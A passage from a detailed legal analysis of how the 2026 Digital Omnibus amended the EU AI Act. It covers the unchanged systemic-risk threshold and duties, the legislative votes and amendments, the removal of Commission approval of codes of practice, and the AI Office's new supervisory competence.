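The final law's numbered amendments to the AI Act go from Article 50(7) to Article 56(6). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, therefore shows no changes to Articles 51 to 55. The pre-omnibus copy of Article 51 on ai-act-law.eu in April 2026 has the same wording on the threshold and on the power to change it.

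| Provision | Before 27 July 2026 | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 51(2), presumption | Training computation "greater than 10^25" | Identical |
| Article 51(3), changing the threshold | By delegated act, when necessary to reflect the state of the art | Identical |
| Article 52, procedure | Notification within two weeks, with a right to contest | Identical |
| Article 53(1), ordinary duties | Documentation, information for downstream companies, copyright policy, training summary | Identical |
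| Article 55(1), systemic-risk duties | Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity | Identical |
| Article 97(2), delegated powers | Five years from 1 August 2024 for the powers in Articles 51 to 53 | Same for those powers, with new ones added for other articles |

The definitions these articles rely on, including "systemic risk", "high-impact capabilities" and "serious incident", are also unchanged. The omnibus amended Article 3 only to change the meaning of "safety component" and to define two classes of smaller company. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refer to an "approved" code of practice, although the omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve one.

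### Whether the threshold still suits current models

Most of the disagreement about this unchanged text is over the 10^25 threshold. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and adding a mechanism for rebutting the classification. By April 2026, tens of models looked likely to pass the threshold within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

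The argument for raising the threshold has a basis in the Act, where the systemic-risk category is meant for the most advanced models. A fixed threshold also covers more and more models that are no longer among the most advanced. Each of their providers has to notify the Commission and then either take on the systemic-risk duties or prove that its model is an exception. The AI Office has to handle all the notifications.

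There are also reasons to leave the threshold alone. Providers can estimate computation before training and know early on whether to expect extra duties, which would be harder with a test based on capabilities. Article 52(2) already lets providers seek an exemption for models that have fallen behind. A higher threshold might also miss models that pose systemic risks. Better algorithms allow developers to get more out of the same computation, and distillation can give a small model some of the abilities of a large one without the large model's training counting towards the small model's total. A model that could help someone carry out a cyberattack also does not become safer because a competitor has trained a bigger one, although this point carries little weight under the Act's definition, which compares models with each other.

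If the Commission decided requests for exceptions quickly, the present threshold would mean little more than some paperwork for providers of lagging models. If it took many months, those providers would have to carry out evaluations and risk assessments in the meantime, and the case for a higher threshold would be stronger. Raising the threshold would not by itself solve the problem of efficient models that fall below it. For those, the Commission would need additional benchmarks or more designations under Annex XIII.

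According to Bertuzzi, the Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider simplification of digital rules, which helps explain why the omnibus did not change it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), citing an internal note that MLex had seen, reported that the Commission would prioritise a review of the threshold that year but set aside the criteria for systemic risk. In April the Commission had still not committed to an update, and the threshold was still 10^25 in Osborne Clarke's text of 30 July 2026.

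## How the Council and Parliament treated the systemic-risk duties

The Council and Parliament left the wording of the systemic-risk duties in Articles 51 to 55 unchanged. The Commission had not proposed changing these articles, but the Council and Parliament could still have done so. They did change other parts of the AI Act that the proposal left alone, for example by adding a ban on "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent.

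Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed no change to the systemic-risk duties, and the list of amendments from other members contains none to Articles 51 to 55. The closest proposals concerned technical standards for model providers, the information they must give other companies, and research before a model's release. Much less is public about what governments asked for in the Council.

### The calendar and the votes

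| Date | Step | For, against, abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission publishes its proposal | – |
| 5 February 2026 | Parliament's rapporteurs present their draft report | – |
| 14 February | Parliament issues lists of members' amendments | – |
| 26 February | Governments' comments on the Council's second compromise text are due | – |
| 13 March | The Council adopts its negotiating mandate | – |
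| 18 March | Parliament's two lead committees adopt their report | 101, 9, 8 |
| 26 March | The full Parliament adopts its negotiating mandate | 569, 45, 23 |
| 7 May | Negotiators reach a provisional agreement | – |
| 2 June | The lead committees approve the agreement | 93, 4, 15 |
| 16 June | The full Parliament adopts the agreed text | 423, 57, 174 |
| 29 June | The Council adopts the same text | – |
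| 27 July | The law enters into force | – |

The duties for many high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, so a law postponing them had to be in force before then. It entered into force six days before that date.

In March, 89% of the members who took part in the plenary vote supported Parliament's mandate. In June, 65% supported the agreed text, and abstentions rose from 23 to 174. Both votes were on the whole package, so they are weak evidence of what members thought of the rules on models.

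### What governments asked for in the Council

The country that holds the Council's six-month presidency drafts compromise texts, and the other governments comment on them. Cyprus held the presidency in the first half of 2026. Many working papers are meant only for governments and EU institutions, so outsiders see less of this stage than of Parliament's work.

*EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI*, an article by Stieffatre for the Brussels news service Agence Europe, described general unease among governments about the Commission's approach. The replies to the first compromise text suggested that the Council was moving towards a stricter version. Malta, Belgium, Spain and France, for instance, opposed the Commission's proposal to take the main responsibility for AI literacy away from companies. This shows that some governments were willing to defend existing duties on companies,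 but not what they thought about the duties on models.

The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects written comments from 21 governments. Seven of them began with general remarks:

- Denmark was positive about the text and said that a targeted extension of deadlines should remain the main aim of the omnibus. It also wanted guidance on the high-risk rules at least six months before they applied.
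- Finland opposed additions, such as new bans, that could delay adoption until close to August.
- Belgium supported the aim of Spain's proposal for a new ban but did not want it to hold up the omnibus.
- Slovenia also supported Spain, and warned against duplicating existing EU laws.
- Ireland wanted both the ban and fixed dates for the high-risk rules. It also asked for a separate definition of "financial institution".
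- Germany said that it was still examining the text, and referred to a position paper from October 2025 and to its comments of 16 January.
- Estonia gave initial views, subject to scrutiny by its parliament.

None of the seven governments mentioned general-purpose models or systemic risk in these general remarks. This is limited evidence of their priorities, because a government with a narrower request would more likely have put it next to the provision concerned. MLex had reported in 2025 that Germany and France wanted a higher threshold for systemic risk, but Germany's general remarks do not repeat that request.

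The compromise text's opening recitals largely repeat the Commission's reasons for the omnibus and say that "certain implementation challenges" make amendments necessary. Estonia asked the presidency to name those challenges because readers who had not worked on the AI Act would struggle to understand the sentence.

Recital 6, on using sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, does mention models. The Commission had wanted to allow this use where "necessary". The presidency's text allowed it for models only "exceptionally and where strictly necessary", and Finland supported the change. The change would limit what model developers could do with personal data but would not affect their duties under Article 55.

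The Council adopted its mandate on 13 March, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The research service also warned that simplification could upset the fragile balance the institutions reached in negotiating the original Act. The rules on general-purpose models were part of that balance, although the warning was not specifically about them.

It is unclear whether any government tried to change Articles 51 to 55 before the Council settled its mandate. If one did, the request had no effect on the final law. The known comments do not show either that governments fought over the systemic-risk duties or that they all agreed to keep them unchanged.

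### The rapporteurs' draft

In Parliament, rapporteurs are the members who draft a committee's position and negotiate on its behalf. Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026) identified the two for the omnibus. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), represented the internal market committee. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal group Renew Europe, represented the civil liberties committee. McNamara already co-chaired a working group on the AI Act's implementation.

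The rapporteurs' draft report of 5 February, the European Parliament's *Ontwerpverslag over het voorstel voor een verordening* (2026) in its Dutch version, contains 24 amendments. Seven concern recitals, and the other 17 concern subjects including AI literacy, sensitive data, certifying bodies, cybersecurity, test schemes, supervision and dates. The amendments skip from Article 50(7) to Article 57, so none changes Chapter V, not even the paragraph on codes of practice, which was the only one in that chapter that the Commission had proposed to change.

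Their cybersecurity amendment applied only to high-risk systems. Such a system would have counted as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 if it met the requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. Providers of models with systemic risk, which have a separate cybersecurity duty under Article 55, could not have relied on this provision.

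The rapporteurs proposed another amendment that was more relevant to systemic risk, a recital saying that the AI Office must have enough staff, money and technical resources, particularly in view of its new powers over systems. The same office checks whether model providers carry out their evaluations and report incidents. If it had to supervise hundreds of chatbots and other systems without more staff, it would presumably have less time for these checks. The negotiators kept the idea, and in its summary of the June vote, the European Parliament noted that the Commission would allocate adequate resources to the office.

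The rapporteurs also declared that they had received input from five organisations: Mistral, AI Sweden, Allied for Startups, the association Applia and the Irish media regulator. The declaration does not record whether Mistral repeated its earlier request to pause the model duties, and the draft contains no such pause.

The draft does not mention Articles 51 to 55, but either of the two rapporteurs might have wanted something more on models. Agence Europe's *MEPs present first amendments to text on revision of AI Act* reported that the draft contained only what they had been able to agree on. Agence Europe's *Revision of AI Act* described the result as minor amendments to the Commission's text.

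### Amendments from other members

Members and political groups then tabled 426 further amendments, numbered 25 to 450 and published in three lists. Parliament sorts such amendments roughly by the provision they change. The European Parliament's *Amendementen 171* (2026), the Dutch version of the list that begins with amendment 171, contains ten amendments to Article 50, the last of which is number 260. Number 261 concerns Article 56(6). Direct changes to Articles 51 to 55 would normally come between amendments to these two articles, but the numbering leaves no gap.

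Members were free to propose changes there. Elsewhere in the same list they tried to amend Articles 25, 27, 40 and 41, none of which the Commission had proposed to rewrite. But nobody used this part of the list to propose raising or lowering the 10^25 threshold, or setting a fixed number of days for reporting incidents, although large companies had asked the Commission to raise the threshold a few months earlier. The list gives no reason.

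An amendment to a recital or a later article could still have affected systemic risk indirectly. The European Outdoor Group's *Publication of the IMCO-LIBE draft report and amendments*, an overview of all three lists, mentions no such amendment. This is weak evidence that none existed, because the trade association wrote the overview to highlight amendments relevant to its own industry.

The table shows the amendments that came closest to the systemic-risk duties. The Greens tabled theirs as a group, and individual members tabled the others.

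| Amendment | Sponsors | What it would have done | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 229 | Greens | Require the Commission to request technical standards for model providers' duties by 2 July 2027 | Fate in committee unclear; the duties did not change |
| 231 | Greens | Require the Commission to write its own specifications by the same date, under certain conditions | Fate in committee unclear; the duties did not change |
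| 233 and 234 | Greens | Give Parliament more information about those specifications and a formal way to challenge them | Fate in committee unclear; the duties did not change |
| 230 | Piotr Müller and Assita Kanko, European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | Abolish the Commission's power to write such specifications | Fate in committee unclear; the duties did not change |
| 220 | Axel Voss, EPP | Limit when a company that fine-tunes a model for a high-risk system becomes a provider | The computation limit remained in the Commission's non-binding guidelines |
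| 221 | Axel Voss, EPP | Require model providers to help companies that build high-risk systems | The final law instead names model suppliers in Article 25(4) |
| 173 and 254 | Brando Benifei and other Social Democrats | Ban AI systems that help with serious crimes, and require safeguards against such output | The ban that negotiators announced covers only sexual content |

The Greens wanted more detailed technical rules for model providers by a fixed date. The AI Act already requires the Commission to request standards for high-risk systems and, where applicable, for the duties in Chapter V. Amendment 229 would have set a deadline of 2 July 2027 for the Chapter V request, which would cover Article 55 as well as the ordinary duties. A standard would matter to companies that train models with systemic risk, because under the Act they can rely on a code of practice only until a harmonised standard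 is available.

Article 41 allows the Commission to write common specifications as a fallback when a request for standards goes wrong, for instance because the work is late or inadequate. A model provider that does not follow them has to show that its own methods are at least equivalent. Amendment 231 would have required the Commission to write them, also by 2 July 2027. The two deadlines were hard to reconcile, because if the Commission had sent its request for model standards in June 2027, it could hardly have known by 2 July whether the fallback was needed.

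Müller and Kanko wanted to delete Article 41. They argued that common specifications create a second route to compliance, which bypasses the normal standards and puts investment in them at risk. Deleting the article would have removed one possible source of detailed rules for model providers on matters such as evaluation. Their amendment and the Greens' differed over who should fill in the technical detail and how soon, but neither would have changed what Article 55 requires.

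Voss's amendment 220 would have given Article 25, which deals with providers of high-risk *systems*, a limit similar to the one-third rule for fine-tuned models in the Commission's guidelines. His stated aim was to give companies that adapt models, especially smaller ones, more legal certainty. Read literally, the amendment might have allowed the recruitment firm from the earlier example, whose fine-tuning falls far below the limit, to argue that it was not the provider even of its own ranking tool.

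Voss's amendment 221 would have required more of the company that trained the model, which would have had to give the recruitment firm technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes that could affect high-risk uses, and reasonable access for testing. Voss argued that new providers often depend on information held by companies above them in the supply chain. For a model with systemic risk, some of this information would presumably come from the evaluations that Article 55 already requires. His text also dropped the exception, still in Article 25(2), for an original provider that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses of its system.

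The Social Democrats' amendments addressed the danger that AI could help someone commit a serious crime, which also matters under Article 55. Amendment 173 would have banned systems that provide operational guidance, planning, instructions or assistance for serious crimes against life or physical integrity, such as murder and terrorism. Amendment 254 would have required providers of systems that generate images, audio or video to take effective measures against such output. Both would have regulated the finished system, so a company could have faced a ban on its chatbot for a capability that it only has to assess and mitigate in the underlying model. In its announcement of the agreement in May, Parliament mentioned a ban on nudification apps and on using AI to create child sexual abuse material.

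Four more amendments, 261 to 264, concerned codes of practice. Virginie Joron and other members of the right-wing Patriots for Europe proposed one that would have let the AI Board, which represents the member states, judge whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. None of the four would have changed the duties themselves.

It is often hard to say whether a particular amendment was defeated, because negotiators for the political groups usually merge tabled amendments into compromise texts. When a committee adopts a compromise, the amendments it replaces fall without a separate vote. A proposal can therefore disappear without a majority rejecting it or its sponsor withdrawing it.

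### The committee report and the March vote

Agence Europe's *MEPs finalise their negotiations on report revising AI Act* reported that the negotiators were close to agreement by 11 March. It refers to obligations for high-risk AI "models" and a ban on AI "models" that generate sexual deepfakes, though under the AI Act both are rules on systems. A reader could easily have concluded that Parliament was rewriting the rules for companies such as OpenAI or Mistral, when it was mostly dealing with products.

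The committees on culture and on legal affairs also gave opinions, and the transport committee sent a letter. Emma Rafowicz drafted the culture committee's opinion for the two lead committees. Such opinions are advisory, so the amendments they propose become part of Parliament's position only if the lead committees or the full chamber adopt them.

The committee voted 101 to 9, with 8 abstentions, on 18 March, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted*. The resulting text, the European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a regulation* (2026), includes a recital on the nudification ban that matters to developers of image models. Under the recital, the ban should not apply to providers that have put effective safety measures in place, nor prevent them from developing the technical ability to generate or alter images. Both the recital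 and the ban are about AI systems.

One press report, PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline*, suggested that the committees had changed a systemic-risk duty. It stated that providers and deployers of models with systemic risk would have to document incidents in a "consistent manner". This would have concerned the duty on serious incidents in Article 55(1)(c).

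There are several reasons to doubt this claim. It rests on two quoted words, gives no article or amendment number, and refers to deployers of models, a role that does not exist in the AI Act. The rapporteurs' draft contains no such change, and neither does the list of members' amendments at the point where Article 55 would come. The words could still have come from a committee opinion or a late compromise, so it remains unconfirmed whether Parliament adopted the change in March. The omnibus left Article 55 unchanged, so the change is not part of the law.

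Even if Parliament did adopt those words, they would probably have had little effect. A company that records one theft of model parameters in detail and another in a single line might have had to use the same format for both. The words would not have created a deadline or widened the definition of a serious incident.

The full Parliament adopted its mandate on 26 March and sent the file back to the lead committees for negotiations, according to its summary of the vote.

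### The agreement of 7 May and the final votes

The negotiators reached agreement in the early hours of 7 May, after six weeks of talks. The agreement changed dates, bans and the division of supervision, but left Articles 51 to 55 unchanged. The negotiators worked from a four-column table showing the Commission's proposal, Parliament's mandate, the Council's mandate and the draft agreement. The 8 May version of the table, marked for finalisation, runs to 228 pages.

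The Council sent its usual letter of commitment on 13 May. The lead committees backed the agreement on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026).

Two groups still tried to change the outcome in the full chamber. Agence Europe's *European Parliament to vote on Tuesday on simplifying EU rules* reported that the Patriots for Europe had tabled a motion to reject the agreement and that the ECR group had tabled amendments to several articles. One amendment would have specified in Article 2 that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of AI systems and models before they go on the market. Another would have tied the high-risk category more closely to a genuine safety function.

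The ECR's research amendment is the late proposal most clearly connected to systemic risk. It concerned an unsettled question, whether the risk duties in Article 55 apply during training. The Commission considers that they do, but a company that disagreed could have used a new, more explicit exemption to argue that it had no duties until release. How much the amendment would have helped depends on its exact wording, since simply repeating the existing exemption in Article 2(8) would not have resolved the disagreement.

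Parliamentary sources told Agence Europe that the ECR amendments would not go to a vote if a large majority supported the compromise. Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, so the amendments probably fell without a separate vote. The result for Article 55 was the same either way, because the text Parliament adopted that day corresponds to the final law. The Patriots' attempt to stop the agreement failed.

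The day after the plenary vote, the Council's secretariat informed the member states' representatives of the result in *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (Council of the EU, 2026). The Council adopted the law on 29 June. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* shows that the regulation is dated 8 July.

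## Codes of practice and the end of Union-wide approval

The omnibus makes one change to Chapter V. It replaces Article 56(6), which concerns codes of practice, the voluntary documents that model providers can follow to show that they meet their duties. The original paragraph allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. Under the new paragraph, the Commission can only assess whether a code is adequate, and it must publish the result.

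### The old and new paragraph

| Task | Original Article 56(6) | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring whether a code achieves its objectives | Commission and AI Board | Commission and AI Board |
| Assessing whether it covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 | Commission and AI Board | Commission, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion |
| Publishing the assessment | Required | Required |
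| Approving the code for the whole EU | Commission, by implementing act | No such power |

The published assessment is therefore older than the omnibus. Under the omnibus, the AI Board advises on such assessments instead of making them jointly with the Commission.

National governments also lost their vote on whether to approve a code. The Commission would have had to use the examination procedure, in which a committee of national representatives votes on the Commission's draft and can block it by qualified majority.

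The Act never defined "general validity". It probably would not have bound companies that refused to sign a code, because the Act lets them show compliance in other ways. The Commission alone supervises model providers, so its own assessment of a code already has much the same practical effect across the EU as approval would have. Approval might have mattered more if 27 national authorities enforced the rules on models, since it would have committed them all to the same view of a code.

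### What a provider gains from a code

Until a harmonised standard is published, a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance with the ordinary duties (Article 53(4)) and the systemic-risk duties (Article 55(2)).

A harmonised standard has a stronger legal effect than a code because it creates a presumption of compliance that the AI Office would have to rebut. If the model company from the earlier example follows a code, it has a recognised way to argue that it complies, but it does not benefit from that presumption.

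In recital 41 of the final law, the European Union uses this difference to justify removing the approval power. It argues that harmonised conditions should exist only where strictly necessary, and that codes have "limited legal effect" because they create no presumption of conformity. The claim about codes is accurate, since even an approved code would have created no such presumption under the original Act. The recital does not discuss whether approval had other benefits, such as giving governments a vote.

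The same recital adds that providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate" under Articles 53(4) and 54(2). The second reference is almost certainly a mistake for Article 55(2), because Article 54(2) does not concern codes. It requires providers based outside the EU to let their EU representatives carry out the agreed tasks.

The mistake matters mainly because Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refer to an "approved" code. Under both articles, a provider that neither adheres to an approved code nor complies with a harmonised standard must demonstrate other adequate means of compliance. Read literally, they would now require this even of a provider that follows a code faithfully.

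Recital 41 is evidence against that reading, expressly for the ordinary duties and, once the recital is corrected, for the systemic-risk duties too. Both articles also begin by letting providers rely on codes within the meaning of Article 56, without mentioning approval. A company that follows an adequate code therefore faces little risk from the word "approved" remaining in the text, although deleting it would have been simpler.

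### The code of July 2025

So far the paragraph matters mainly for one document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts prepared it with input from many stakeholders, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes its three chapters:

- Transparency, for all model providers, includes a form for recording the information that Article 53 requires.
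- Copyright, also for all model providers, offers practical ways to set up the copyright policy.
- Safety and Security is for the few providers whose models have systemic risk, and sets out practices for managing that risk.

The code can make a general duty much more specific. For example, Article 55 does not set a deadline in days for reporting serious incidents, but signatories to the code commit to sending a first report within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

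The Commission confirmed the code as an official compliance tool on 1 August 2025, the day before the model duties took effect, according to MLex's *AI Act’s code of practice as official compliance tool confirmed* (2025). Both the Commission and the AI Board had assessed it as adequate. The Commission did not then approve it by implementing act, so the code already had the only status available under the new Article 56(6).

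### Who signed and who did not

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It listed xAI separately, for the Safety and Security chapter only. At least one company, Accexible, was on the Commission's list in April but not in September. The Commission gives no reason for such changes on its page.

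Meta refused to sign any of the code. According to the technology news site TechInformed, Meta called the code too restrictive and said it set Europe "down the wrong path", while xAI criticised the chapters it rejected for "overreach". The site also reported that no Chinese company was on the first list of signatories. The September list does not include DeepSeek or Alibaba, two of China's best-known model developers.

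All of these companies have the same duties for any general-purpose model they place on the EU market, but they differ in how they show compliance.

| Provider | Ordinary duties, Article 53 | Systemic-risk duties, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatory of the whole code, with a systemic-risk model | Follows the Transparency and Copyright chapters | Follows the Safety and Security chapter |
| Signatory of the whole code, without such a model | Follows the Transparency and Copyright chapters | Has none |
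| xAI | Shows other adequate means | Follows the Safety and Security chapter for any systemic-risk model |
| Meta and other non-signatories | Shows other adequate means | Shows other adequate means for any systemic-risk model |

The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes signing as a signal that a provider intends to adhere to the code. If the model company signed and then skipped an evaluation that the code requires, it could not rely on its signature to show compliance.

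If the company refused to sign the code, it would have to design its own measures and explain to the AI Office why they were adequate. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that it could do this by comparing its measures with those in an adequate code. It could also expect more requests for information, because the AI Office would know less about how it complies.

The European Commission says that signatories of the code of practice get less administrative burden and more legal certainty. They have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the code consistently. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal shows that a large company could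 decline, though the prospect of smaller fines is a reason to sign.

There is no deadline for signing. The European Commission says that a provider that neither has nor plans a model with systemic risk may also sign the Safety and Security chapter.

### How the clause changed in negotiations

The European Commission's amendment had a drafting flaw. It replaced only the "first subparagraph" of Article 56(6), but the approval power was in the second. Read literally, the amendment would have kept the power that the Commission wanted to remove. By February 2026, the Council presidency's text replaced the whole paragraph, and the final law does the same.

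France wanted to keep the power and asked for the amendment to be deleted, expressing a "strong reservation" in written comments that the Council of the European Union collected that month. It expected codes to become a cornerstone of a society that uses AI, and argued that only implementing acts guaranteed governments effective control over them. It thought an opinion from the AI Board offered less legal certainty and oversight. France also argued that governments bear most of the operational and budgetary consequences of these decisions, and that involving them early reduces the risk of conflicting interpretations.

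The argument about costs is weak for codes on general-purpose AI models, because the Commission supervises those models. It is stronger for codes on marking AI-generated content, which lost their approval procedure in the same omnibus. France's argument about control applies to both kinds of code, since a code can shape what companies do even if it has little formal effect.

The Council did not adopt France's position. Its mandate of 13 March added the explanation about "limited legal effect", which was not in the February text and was perhaps a response to the French objection. The wrong reference to Article 54(2) first appeared in the same passage. The negotiators' table of 8 May shows the error in the Council's mandate and the draft agreement, but not in the European Commission's proposal. The lawyers who finalised the text did not correct it.

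The European Parliament accepted the end of approval. Its one small addition would have required the Commission, when assessing a code, to take utmost account of "other relevant competent authorities" as well as the Board. Parliament did not specify which authorities it meant, and the negotiators dropped the phrase.

In its comments, France proposed raising the systemic-risk threshold in Article 51 from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, arguing that the existing figure no longer reflected the state of the art and imposed heavy duties on models without a proven systemic risk. The model company's planned model, at 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, would have fallen below the higher threshold. Germany wanted the Act itself to include the one-third rule that determines when a company that fine-tunes a model becomes its provider. The final law includes neither change.

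The negotiators' table also lists no amendment in Parliament's column that would change how providers document serious incidents, so the press report that Parliament had voted for such a change in March was wrong.

### Whether the change weakens the duties

For now, the change barely affects what providers must do. The Commission had not used its approval power, the code remains adequate, and companies that reject it must still prove compliance in another way. Signatories lost the chance for their code to gain firmer legal status, since the Commission could presumably revise a published assessment more easily than an implementing act.

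If the experts revise the code as models become more capable, the Commission can assess the new version without waiting for a committee of governments. That should make it easier to keep the code up to date. It also means governments could not vote down a revision they considered too weak or too strict.

The Commission keeps a stronger power under Article 56(9), which the omnibus did not amend. If a code was not ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office finds it inadequate, the Commission may adopt an implementing act setting common rules for carrying out the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Governments would then get the kind of vote that France wanted to keep. The common rules would be binding, so Meta could not opt out of them as it could by declining to sign a code.

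The Commission cannot currently use this power, because the code was ready in time and passed its assessment. The AI Office would first have to find the code inadequate, for instance because it no longer covered an important part of Article 55. Such a finding might no longer count, because Recital 117 of the AI Act seems to treat the common rules as a fallback for when the Act started to apply. But Article 56(9) itself applies the date only to an unfinished code. The Commission must also keep monitoring codes under Article 56(6), so it would be odd if it could do nothing about one that had become inadequate.

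The practical obstacle to imposing common rules may be greater than the legal one. The Commission would have to reject a code that it has endorsed and that many leading developers have signed. Those developers would lose the compliance route that the Commission had encouraged them to take. The Commission would probably try to get the code revised first.

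## Which AI systems came under the AI Office

The AI Office already supervised the developers of general-purpose models. The omnibus also put it in sole charge of many products those developers build on their models, such as chatbots. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made this change by rewriting Article 75(1) of the AI Act. National market surveillance authorities still supervise the systems that paragraph doesn't cover.

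The paragraph covers two groups of AI systems. Point (a) covers systems whose developer also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and point (b) covers systems in very large online platforms and search engines.

### The tests in Article 75(1)

A company can find its supervisor by answering five questions in order:

1. Is the system a designated very large online platform or search engine, or part of one? If so, the AI Office supervises its provider, whoever developed the model, and only question 5 remains.
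2. Is the system based on a general-purpose model? If not, a national authority supervises it.
3. Did the same provider, or companies in the same undertaking, develop both the model and the system? If not, a national authority supervises it.
4. Does one of four exceptions apply? If so, a national authority supervises it.
5. Does the matter concern the provider's duties or a deployer's? The AI Office supervises a deployer only if it is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking.

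The first question is whether a system is part of a designated platform. If it is, it comes under the AI Office even if it would otherwise fall under one of the four exceptions, because those apply only to systems covered on the ground that they use their provider's own model.

The AI Office has exclusive competence, so a national authority cannot pursue the same provider in parallel. Its competence covers all the duties the Act imposes for the system, from the bans in Article 5 to the high-risk requirements, once those apply.

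The second question is about the model, so the system itself can have a single narrow purpose. Article 75(1) refers to systems *based on* a general-purpose model, and a ranking tool can be one of those. In written comments that the Council of the EU collected in February 2026, Austria argued that high-risk systems could not come under the AI Office at all, because assessors test a high-risk system against its specific intended purpose and a general-purpose system has no such purpose. But the final law has specific rules for high-risk systems under the AI Office, which would be pointless if there were no such systems.

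Under recital 31, the European Data Protection Supervisor remains responsible for AI systems that EU institutions use or put on the market.

### How the wording changed

| Version | The AI Office's power | Exceptions and additions |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act of 2024 | Could monitor and supervise a system if the same provider developed the model; not exclusive | No exceptions, and no platform branch |
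| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Exclusive, if the same provider developed both | Exception for Annex I products; platform branch added |
| Council mandate, 13 March 2026 | Exclusive | Further exceptions for critical infrastructure, law enforcement, border management, judicial authorities and financial institutions |
| Parliament mandate, 26 March 2026 | Full powers of a market surveillance authority, as in the proposal | A duty to promote innovation, competitiveness and fundamental rights |
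| Final law, July 2026 | Exclusive, including where companies in the same undertaking developed the two | Four exceptions to the own-model branch, none to the platform branch; unrelated deployers stay under national supervision |

The Commission's proposal required the model and the AI system to come from the "same provider", so a group could have avoided the AI Office by training its model in one company and selling its chatbot through another. Poland warned the Council of the EU about this loophole and asked for a test based on the companies' actual relationship. By then the Council presidency's draft already included providers in the same undertaking, and the final law does too.

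The final law does not define "undertaking", although Czechia and Italy had asked for clarification. Czechia pointed out that the Act's article on fines uses the same word for a single offender, and Italy suggested that "group" might be clearer. In EU competition law, an undertaking is an economic unit that can include a parent company and the subsidiaries it controls. If the word has that meaning here, a wholly owned subsidiary clearly belongs to its parent's undertaking. A joint venture, or a start-up in which a model developer holds a large minority stake, would be harder to classify.

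Most of the exceptions came from the Council. Its presidency had added critical infrastructure by February. The Council of the EU's *Explanatory note on the third compromise text* (2026), dated 6 March, then extended the exceptions to law enforcement, border management, judicial authorities and financial institutions. The Council's mandate a week later kept these exceptions, as SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* reported.

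Parliament's additional paragraph would also have required the AI Office to coordinate closely with data protection authorities. The negotiators deleted the paragraph, according to their table of 8 May. A recital from the committee report of the European Parliament (2026) became recital 4 of the final law, with small changes. It calls on the Commission and national authorities to avoid overlaps, inconsistent interpretations and divergent enforcement.

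### The four exceptions

The exception for products covers AI systems related to products regulated under the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The authorities that already check those products remain responsible for overseeing the AI in them. The exception for critical infrastructure refers to point 2 of Annex III, which lists safety components used, for example, in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas or electricity.

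The exception for the administration of justice covers only part of point 8 of Annex III. Point 8 includes systems that help courts research and interpret facts and law, and systems meant to influence elections. Of these, only the court systems stay with national authorities. The AI Office supervises a tool for influencing voters if the same developer built both the tool and its underlying model.

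The remaining exception depends on who provides the system. It covers systems from law-enforcement authorities, border management authorities and certain financial institutions. A police force that trains its own model and builds an analysis tool on it stays under national supervision. If the force buys a similar tool from a model developer, the AI Office supervises the developer, while a national authority supervises the police as a deployer.

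Germany had wanted a broader exemption for finance. It would have covered all systems for credit scoring and for pricing life and health insurance, as the proposal did for Annex I products, so that financial supervisors would keep oversight of them. The exception in the final law can cover only tools that a financial institution itself provides, so a developer that builds a credit-scoring tool on its own model and sells it to banks comes under the AI Office.

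This exception also has a drafting problem. It applies "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)", but Article 74(6) is about financial institutions. Austria's comments to the Council of the EU cite Article 74(8) for the supervision of areas such as law enforcement. If the condition applied to all three kinds of body, the exception would not cover police and border authorities. The condition makes more sense if it limits only the words "financial institutions", which come directly before it.

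Other public bodies have no exception. The Netherlands had wanted national authorities to keep their powers over systems used for public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A welfare office that trained a general-purpose model and used it to assess benefit claims would come under the AI Office as provider and deployer. Few welfare offices train such models today, but the Netherlands expected training them to become much easier for smaller organisations.

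### Platforms and the Digital Services Act

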